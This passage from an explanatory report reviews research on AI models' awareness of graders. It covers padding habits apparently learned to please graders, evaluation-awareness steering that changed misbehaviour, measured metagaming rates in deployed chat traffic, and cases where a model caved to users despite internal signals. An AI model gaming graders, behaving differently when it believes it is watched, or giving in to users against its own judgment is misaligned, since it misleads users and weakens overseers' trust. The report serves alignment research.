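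These habits are the closest match to graders' biases towards length and tone. Anthropic thinks graders encouraged the habits, and says they aren't obviously desirable. A user who wants working code gains little from a sentence about how carefully the model followed instructions.

Any push of this kind can disturb a model, whatever the direction represents. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's awareness of being evaluated, the model misbehaved more. Pushes in arbitrary directions had a similar effect, though usually a smaller one, and the pushes made the answers worse in general. For the later experiment, the researchers chose a push weak enough to leave answer quality almost unchanged.

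The result is evidence against the simplest version of the habit explanation, in which the model adds these remarks without any view of the grader. But it doesn't show that the model chose them by predicting the grader's tastes. The model could have learned a reflex to add them whenever a task looks graded, and suppressing the impression of being graded would suppress that reflex too. A contrastive belief test could distinguish such a reflex from a prediction of the grader's tastes.

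Anthropic also edited training prompts to make them look more like real use. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but signs of grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the original prompts must also have been causing the habits.

### Graders in ordinary conversation

Most of this evidence comes from programming, computer use and constructed dilemmas, often during training. References to graders seem much rarer in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, counting cases that an automatic monitor flagged and people confirmed. The figure was about 0.01% of conversations in OpenAI's internal use of Codex. The two figures come from different models, and neither includes reasoning about graders that the models didn't write down. Anthropic's measurements of its own model's internal activity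 give some support to the low figures, because they also showed limited signs of grader awareness when Anthropic staff used the model for programming.

None of these studies tested whether thinking about a grader makes a chat answer longer, more heavily formatted or more agreeable. The 5% figure for Opus 4.8 covers all of its reinforcement learning, and Anthropic gives no separate rate for conversation, although the signs appeared in text addressed to users as well as in code. A low rate in ChatGPT would be consistent with any of the explanations for padding, because a model can take its grader into account without writing about it.

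Researchers could repeat the Anthropic experiment on chat. They would push a model's activity away from the representation of a grader, then count the words and bullet points in its answers and how often it gave in to a mistaken user. If padding fell but the model still adapted its answers to each user's needs, it would be more likely that the model had been padding for the grader.

A few isolated observations concern agreement with users. When Opus 4.8 dropped a correct claim because a user had objected, a feature that researchers had labelled "not legitimate" became active, which suggests that the model was not simply persuaded. Anthropic also reports a conversation in which a writer swore at Mythos 5 over errors in a draft. In its visible reasoning, the model accepted the criticisms as fair, but the autoencoder described the user as manipulative and the assistant as "caving to pressure".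 Neither the feature label nor the autoencoder's description mentions a grader. Researchers picked both cases because the model's internal activity seemed to conflict with its output, so the cases can't show how often a model gives way for such reasons. The autoencoder may also have invented parts of its description.
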